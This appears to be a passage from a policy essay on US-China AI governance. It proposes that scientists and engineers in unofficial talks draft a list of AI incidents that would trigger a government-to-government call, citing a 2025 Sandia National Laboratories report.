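Experts in unofficial talks could help more directly with the details the governments have left open. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends bringing more scientists and engineers into these talks to identify technical problems and solutions. They could, for example, draft a list of AI incidents that should trigger a call and test it against past cases such as the Hugging Face breach. Either government could adopt the list without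 having to admit it had negotiated one.
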